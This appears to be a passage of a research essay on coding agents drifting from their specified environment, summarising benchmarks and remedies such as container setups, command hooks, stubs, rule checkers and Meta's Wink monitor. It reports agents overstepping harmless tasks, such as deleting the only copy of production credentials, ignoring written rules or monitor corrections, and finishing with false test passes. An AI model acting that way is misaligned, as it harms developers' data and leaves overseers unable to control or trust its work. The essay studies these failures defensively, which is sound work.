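A larger experiment avoids that problem by judging agents with fixed rules instead of a model. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave agents harmless requests that they could complete without overstepping. In one, the agent had to tidy a folder that contained two junk files, two project files and an old file with the only copy of some production credentials. Deleting the credentials counted as overstepping.

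There were 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs in Claude Code, OpenHands, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. The researchers recorded shell commands and the agents' internal tool calls, and compared the files before and after each run. A program then checked these records for forbidden actions. Three models ran in all four products, and overstepped in the following shares of runs:

| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
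|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped about 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands. The researchers attribute OpenHands' low rates to the fact that it asks before it continues, while the other three tools go ahead by default. OpenHands also completed more of the tasks than Claude Code (74.8% versus 69.9%), so doing less work doesn't explain its low rates.

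As in ANCHOR, though, the products differ in more than one way. OpenHands also had twice as much time per run, and the researchers left out the few OpenHands runs that still timed out.

The checking program made too few mistakes to explain the gap between Claude Code and OpenHands. In a sample of 50 runs, it flagged 25, and human reviewers upheld 19 of those flags. All six errors came from one type of scenario. In a repeat of the experiment, the overall rate was 12.4% for Claude Code and 2.3% for OpenHands, and that type of scenario accounted for about 2 percentage points of Claude Code's rate.

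Most of these actions weren't drift, because only 169 of the 500 scenarios stated outright what was off limits, and few concerned where commands run. The scenarios about packages come closest to testing for drift. In the repeat, agents overstepped in 20% of those runs in Claude Code, 7.2% in Gemini CLI, 4% in Codex CLI and none in OpenHands, but there were only 25 such scenarios.

Instructions still reduced overstepping in a permissive product. In a separate test of 76 scenarios in Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 3.9% of runs when the request spelled out what the agent could do, and in 15.8% when the researchers removed that passage. But across the 500 more varied scenarios, explicit limits lowered the rate by only about 3 percentage points for the two models with published figures.

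### What a shared scaffold leaves unexplained

Differences between products that use the same model are the best evidence that the setup contributes to drift. But models also differ within one product, where they share the same prompts and tools, so the setup alone can't explain those differences. In OpenCode, the share of ANCHOR checks passed ranged from 34.3% for Qwen-3.5-Flash to 67.9% for GPT-5.3-Codex. In OpenHands, the rate of unnecessary changes to the environment ranged from 3.5% to 53% across models.

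A scaffold can suit one model better than another. Of the three models that Qu and colleagues ran in every product, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped more than the other two in Claude Code and less than either in Codex CLI, though its difference from MiniMax-M2.7 in Codex CLI could be due to chance. There may therefore be no general answer to whether the model or the scaffold is to blame, because the result depends on the combination.

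Lost activation also explains only some cases. `uv run pytest` finds the project's environment in any shell that can find uv, even if the environment hasn't been activated. If an agent is told to use that command but types plain `pytest`, lost activation isn't the reason.

Even then, whether a habit does any harm depends on the setup. Daniel_Welsh's agent typed `npm`, which would have been correct in the container but was wrong because Cursor's shell opened on his own machine. In *Forcing agents to use venv*, a user wanted the agent's shell to start in the project's virtual environment every time but couldn't find where to configure this, and a reply on Cursor's forum mentioned an open bug ticket. If the shell had started in the virtual environment, the agent's `python3` command would have used the project's Python, and the test the agent abandoned would probably have run.

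## What keeps an agent in the specified environment?

If the agent's shell opens in the specified environment, the agent doesn't have to remember to use it. Other remedies redirect a wrong command, stop it with an error, or restate the rule after a violation. Rewording the instruction in the context file relies most on the model, which has to follow the instruction at every command.

### Starting the agent in the container

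In the earlier `tomllib` example, plain `pytest` passed only because it ran on the host's Python 3.12. If the developer starts the agent inside the container instead, the same command uses the container's Python 3.10, and the agent sees the error.

Haslam, in *Claude should make friends with devcontainers*, describes running Claude Code in a devcontainer, a container whose definition is stored with the project so that an editor such as VS Code can open the project inside it. Installing the agent was easy, but using it was less pleasant. Claude Code's credentials didn't carry over from the host, so every rebuild meant logging in again. Claude Code also files its session history under the project's path, so it treats a project that is at `/home/alex/project` on the host and `/workspace/project` in the container as two projects.

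Installing Claude Code in the container also burdens teammates who don't use it, because everyone who builds the container gets it. An agent inside one container can't easily work with other containers. If a project has separate containers for the application, database and cache, the agent can reach only its own unless someone sets up access to Docker.

The container also has to be the project's own. Haslam notes that Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs Claude Code in a small virtual machine, ignores the project's devcontainer and supplies a fresh environment. An agent there can't access the host's packages, but it could still run tests with Python 3.12 when the project specifies another version.

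Starting the agent in the container works whichever of the five explanations is correct. The agent may still type `pytest` out of habit or have forgotten the rule, but the tests run in the right place anyway. So if fewer tests run in the wrong environment after this change, that doesn't show why they ran there before. A failure would be more informative, because if the agent started in the container and still used the wrong Python, the location of its shell couldn't be the whole cause.

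### Redirecting commands with a hook

Haslam now keeps Claude Code on the host and uses a hook to prefix its shell commands with `docker exec` and the container's name. The agent types `pytest`, the hook adds the prefix, and the tests run on Python 3.10. The credentials, session history and agent's access to Docker stay on the host. The scaffold runs the hook every time, so the setup doesn't depend on the model following an instruction to use the container.

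A plain prefix doesn't work for every command. If the agent types `pip install tomli && pytest`, the host's shell splits the line at `&&`, sends the installation to the container, and then runs `pytest` on the host. To avoid this, the hook has to pass the whole line to a shell inside the container. It also has to account for different paths, since a test file's path under `/home/alex/project` doesn't exist in a container that has the project at `/workspace/project`.

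Some commands belong on the host. Haslam says that every shell command goes through the container, but also that Claude can still use Docker and GitHub's command-line tool on the host. The hook presumably has a list of exceptions, which somebody has to keep up to date.

Haslam says the one unsolved part is starting the container. It starts only when VS Code opens the project, so CLAUDE.md includes an instruction for Claude to check that it is running at the beginning of a session and ask the user to start it if necessary. Haslam finds this "a bit brittle", and it again depends on the agent following a written rule. But if the agent forgets to check and the container isn't running, `docker exec` fails with an error, which is much easier to notice than a false pass.

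A hook doesn't show why the agent chose the wrong command, and neither does starting the agent in the container. But the hook receives the command as the agent wrote it, so a developer could log the original before the hook changes it. The share of test commands that lack `docker compose exec` would roughly measure how often the agent would have drifted without the hook. This would probably be an overestimate, because an agent whose plain `pytest` keeps working has little reason to type the longer command.

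A hook can also check the result instead of the command. Anthropic describes a Stop hook, which runs a script when Claude is about to finish and keeps it working until the script succeeds. If the script runs `docker compose exec app pytest`, the `tomllib` error comes up even if the agent did all its own testing on the host. The agent has still drifted, but the developer doesn't get broken code with a report that the tests passed. This adds a test run each time the agent tries to finish. Claude Code also ends the turn anyway after the hook has blocked it eight times in a row, so the hook can't guarantee that the tests pass.

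### A stub that prints the right command

Armin Ronacher, who created the Python web framework Flask, replaced the plain tool with a stub. *Use Interceptors to teach Claude Code to use uv* (Hopper, 2025) explains how to do this for a single project. The developer writes small scripts named `python`, `python3` and `pip`, and uses direnv to put the scripts' folder at the front of PATH whenever a shell enters the project. When an agent runs `python hello.py`, the stub prints a message to use `uv run` instead and exits with an error.

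For the pytest example, the developer would add a script named `pytest` on the host:

1. The agent types `pytest`, and the host's shell finds the stub first.
2. The stub prints "Run tests with `docker compose exec app pytest`" and exits with an error.
3. The scaffold adds this message to the agent's next prompt.
4. The agent runs the command from the message. The stub isn't on the container's PATH, so the real pytest starts there.

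Each slip uses up one round of the agent's loop, which is a small loss compared with a false pass. The upkeep is modest, but every command name needs its own stub, and developers who type `pytest` in the same folder will also hit it. The stub also needs a shell that loads direnv, and a scaffold update can break that, as the Cursor user found in September 2025. A gentler version prints the reminder and then runs the correct command, which saves the extra round but gives the agent less reason to change.

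The message and the corrected command stay in the context window, where the agent can copy them until the session ends or compaction removes them. Hopper writes that the message trains the agent to use better patterns, though the model itself doesn't change.

The timing of the errors can therefore help explain them. Errors mostly at the first test command would suggest habit, while later errors would suggest that the rule had lost influence or been removed during context compaction. To record the timing, a developer would only need to make the stub write the time of each call to a file.

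### Turning the context file into checks

Writing stubs by hand is practical for two or three commands, but Sharma's ContextCov generates them from the whole instruction file. A language model rewrites each rule as a self-contained statement, and Claude Code writes a small program to check it. For rules about commands, ContextCov puts a script in front of the real tool. The script runs the checks, then either passes the command to the tool or blocks it and reports which rule was broken. Other programs check the project's code and structure.

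Sharma tested this with GPT-5.2 in OpenCode on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real GitHub issues from 12 Python projects. The issues are older than today's coding agents, so Sharma had a language model write an AGENTS.md for each project from its contributor guide and configuration files. In some runs, the agent had only this file. In others, it also got up to five rounds of feedback from either ContextCov or Claude Opus 4.5 acting as a critic.

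| Feedback | Final patches without violations | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 as critic | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| ContextCov | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The low score with the critic suggests that extra rounds of feedback don't help by themselves. Runs with the critic averaged more rounds than runs with ContextCov (2.85 against 1.67) and still ended with more violations than runs with no feedback. ContextCov's messages were more useful, probably because they named the rule the agent had broken and where.

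The comparison favors ContextCov, however, because the same checks produced both the feedback and the score. Human reviewers confirmed only 82.8% of 384 violations that the checks had flagged in the projects' existing code, so the agent may have spent some of its effort satisfying faulty checks.

The most relevant result for environment drift is that the violations remaining with ContextCov all concerned source code rather than commands. But Sharma scored the other runs by applying the checks afterwards, and a finished patch doesn't show which commands an agent ran, so we can't tell how many wrong commands ContextCov prevented.

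The checks made the average run about 29% longer, from 328 seconds to 422. They also enforce vague rules strictly. "Use pnpm" blocks npm, yarn and bun everywhere, even if the developer meant only one folder. "Run tests in the container" might stop the agent from testing a small script meant to run on the host. In pylint, the project with the most checks (135), the agent solved none of six tasks with ContextCov and three without feedback, though six tasks are too few to show that the checks were the cause.

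### Corrections during and after a session

A second model can check for broken rules that no simple program could recognize. *Wink* (Nanda, Maddila et al., 2026) describes such a system, which Meta uses with its own developers. At regular intervals, a language model reads the agent's trajectory and checks for ignored instructions, unrequested changes, endless loops and repeated tool errors. If it finds any of these, it adds a correction, hidden from the developer, to the agent's context.

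One of Nanda and colleagues' examples is close to environment drift. The agent called its shell with the wrong arguments, and Wink told it to run a script named `activate.sh` before the tests. The agent did so, and the command worked. They classify this as a tool error and don't mention the agent breaking any instruction.

A 15-day test ran Wink on half of the live traffic. A language model judged that the agent had recovered in 90.9% of the 5,194 sessions where Wink intervened once, and in 79.1% of the 5,360 where it intervened several times. The first figure is higher partly because an agent that recovers straight away is less likely to need a second correction, so its session tends to fall in the first group. The rate for both groups together is 84.9%.

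Some of these agents would have recovered without help. A separate experiment measured Wink's effect better because it compared sessions with corrections to sessions in which Wink only monitored the agent. Wink found misbehavior in 15.1% of its checks with corrections and 18.6% without, a reduction of a little under a fifth. This is smaller than the recovery rates might suggest, partly because a correction can't prevent the first mistake. In the larger test, developers had to intervene 4.2% less often per session.

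The corrections also arrive late, because Wink doesn't make the agent wait, and in the separate experiment it checked every five steps. In the `tomllib` example, the agent could run `pytest` on the host, see a pass and finish before the next check. The agent can also ignore a correction. When Nanda and colleagues examined a sample of sessions in which the agent hadn't recovered, it had ignored the correction in 37% of them.

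Ding and colleagues tested feedback that arrives after the session is over. In the OctoBench experiment described earlier, they added the checks an agent had failed to the user's request and ran the task again. Counting only runs that passed every check, all four models improved:

| Model | First attempt | With feedback | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM-4.6 | 21.4% | 38.2% | 16.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 23.5% | 35.3% | 11.8 |
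| MiniMax-M2.1 | 34.1% | 44.2% | 10.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.4% | 45.6% | 7.2 |

Something had already gone wrong in each of these tasks, so some would probably have gone better on a second attempt anyway. Ding and colleagues don't report a rerun without feedback, so it's unclear how much of the gain was luck. Even with the failed rules spelled out, every model broke at least one rule in more than half of the runs.

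If an agent switches to the specified environment after feedback, that shows it was able to comply, but not why it drifted. A message that names the rule may correct an agent that types `pytest` out of habit. It may also correct an agent that lost the rule in a long context, because the message restates it, or one that gave the context file low priority, because the rule now appears in the user's request.

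### Better tools and better information

Some remedies leave the agent free to choose but make the right action easier. CODE-KIT, built by Do and colleagues, does this with written rules for avoiding misbehavior and five special tools, such as one that edits a single function. For each task, a language model selects the relevant rules and tools. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, CODE-KIT reduced average misbehavior by 52% in smolagents and 32% in OpenHands. The rules alone hardly changed the average. Do and colleagues conclude that prompting is insufficient while an agent keeps its general-purpose tools.

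But that average covers 11 kinds of misbehavior, most of them about code and files. The rates for unnecessary changes to the environment look quite different:

| What the agent received | smolagents | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 6.5% | 26.2% |
| Written rules | 8.3% | 17.6% |
| All five tools | 2.0% | 18.4% |
| CODE-KIT's selection | 7.4% | 16.4% |

In smolagents, CODE-KIT made the agent slightly worse. In OpenHands, the written rules alone achieved most of the improvement. These results don't fit well with the conclusion that rules don't work without better tools, at least for the environment. None of the five tools runs commands, so there was little reason to expect them to keep packages in the right place. The figures also come from the language-model judge, whose verdicts on environment changes had little human confirmation.

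JetBrains' *We Stopped AI Agents From Installing Into the Wrong Python* (2026) describes a skill that lets an agent ask PyCharm, a Python code editor, which Python a file should use and whether uv, Poetry or another tool manages it. The skill doesn't change the agent's commands. JetBrains tested six models three times on 28 tasks, such as running tests or installing a library, and deducted points if the agent changed the system's own Python. With the skill, the average success rate rose from 68% to 98%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved the most, from 36% to 96%.

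JetBrains sells the product it was testing, but the difference is too large to dismiss for that reason alone. The difference supports the setup explanation, because the same models mostly chose the right Python once they could look it up. But the blog post doesn't mention any instruction about the environment in the runs without the skill, so most of those failures weren't drift.

The skill may also have helped by reminding the agent that the choice of Python matters. JetBrains could have separated the two effects by adding runs in which a context file gave the path to the right Python. If those runs had done as well, a single line of text would have been enough.

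### Wording the rule

Most developers start with the context file. For Claude Code, Anthropic recommends keeping each file under 200 lines and writing rules that are concrete enough to verify, such as "Run `npm test` before committing" instead of "Test your changes". If Claude keeps breaking a rule, Anthropic says, the file is probably too long and the rule is getting lost. It also recommends using words like "IMPORTANT" for emphasis.

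The advice about length has little experimental support. McMillan tested whether Claude Code followed a rule to mark functions with a comment. It did so for 60.0% of functions with a 25-line file, 65.2% with 100 lines, 67.7% with 250 and 64.0% with 500. The shortest file had the lowest score, but the differences were small enough to be chance. The study had a 70% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, so it could have missed a modest effect. Some real files are also longer than the 500 lines it tested.

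McMillan also tested whether an instruction in AGENTS.md that contradicts the rule affects compliance. Compliance was 63.7% without the contradictory instruction and 64.1% with it. The type of task made a much bigger difference. Claude Code followed the rule for 71.3% of functions when it built a new page and 45.1% when it reworked an existing menu.

How a developer phrases a rule seems to matter more than the length of the file. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan et al., 2026) tested four wordings of a similar rule, placed as the last line of the context file in 86 tasks. One was a direct instruction to add the comment `# @tracked` to every Python function the agent added or changed. The others included a reason, began with "If you add or modify a Python function", or prohibited adding or modifying a function without the comment. A session counted as compliant only if every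 such function had the comment.

| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% |
| Direct, with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% |
| Conditional | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% |
| Prohibition | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% |

The fourth model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, stayed below 1.5% with every wording. For the other three, the conditional wording did worse than both direct wordings. Giving a reason helped gpt-oss-120b, hurt Claude Sonnet 5 and made no clear difference to Claude Opus 5, so a team whose members use different agents may not find one wording that works for every agent.

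All four versions had the same default and put the rule in the same place in the file, so only the instruction's effect could differ in the earlier formula for odds. For Claude Sonnet 5, the odds that a whole session complied were about 12 times as high with the direct wording as with the prohibition. A failure caused by weak wording can therefore look like the result of a strong habit or a neglected context file.

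For the pytest example, these results favor "Run all tests with `docker compose exec app pytest`" over "If you run tests, use the container". They are weaker evidence about "Never run `pytest` on the host", because the prohibition in the experiment used a double negative to require a comment, while this rule only forbids an action. Tsuchida and colleagues also tested only one sentence per style, so a particular sentence may have been unusually good or bad.

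Neither experiment compares a vague rule with a specific one or tests the effect of emphasis in capital letters. Naming the exact command is still sensible, because it leaves the agent less to work out and fits Gloaguen and colleagues' counts of tool use. The command also has to exist, and running `/doctor prompt-audit` in Claude Code now checks its instruction files for outdated commands and contradictions.

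Anthropic also suggests using CLAUDE.md to tell Claude what to keep during compaction, such as test commands. This suggestion has better experimental support than the advice about length, because violations in Chen's tests depended on whether the summary kept the rule. Such an instruction would be most useful for preserving corrections typed into the chat.
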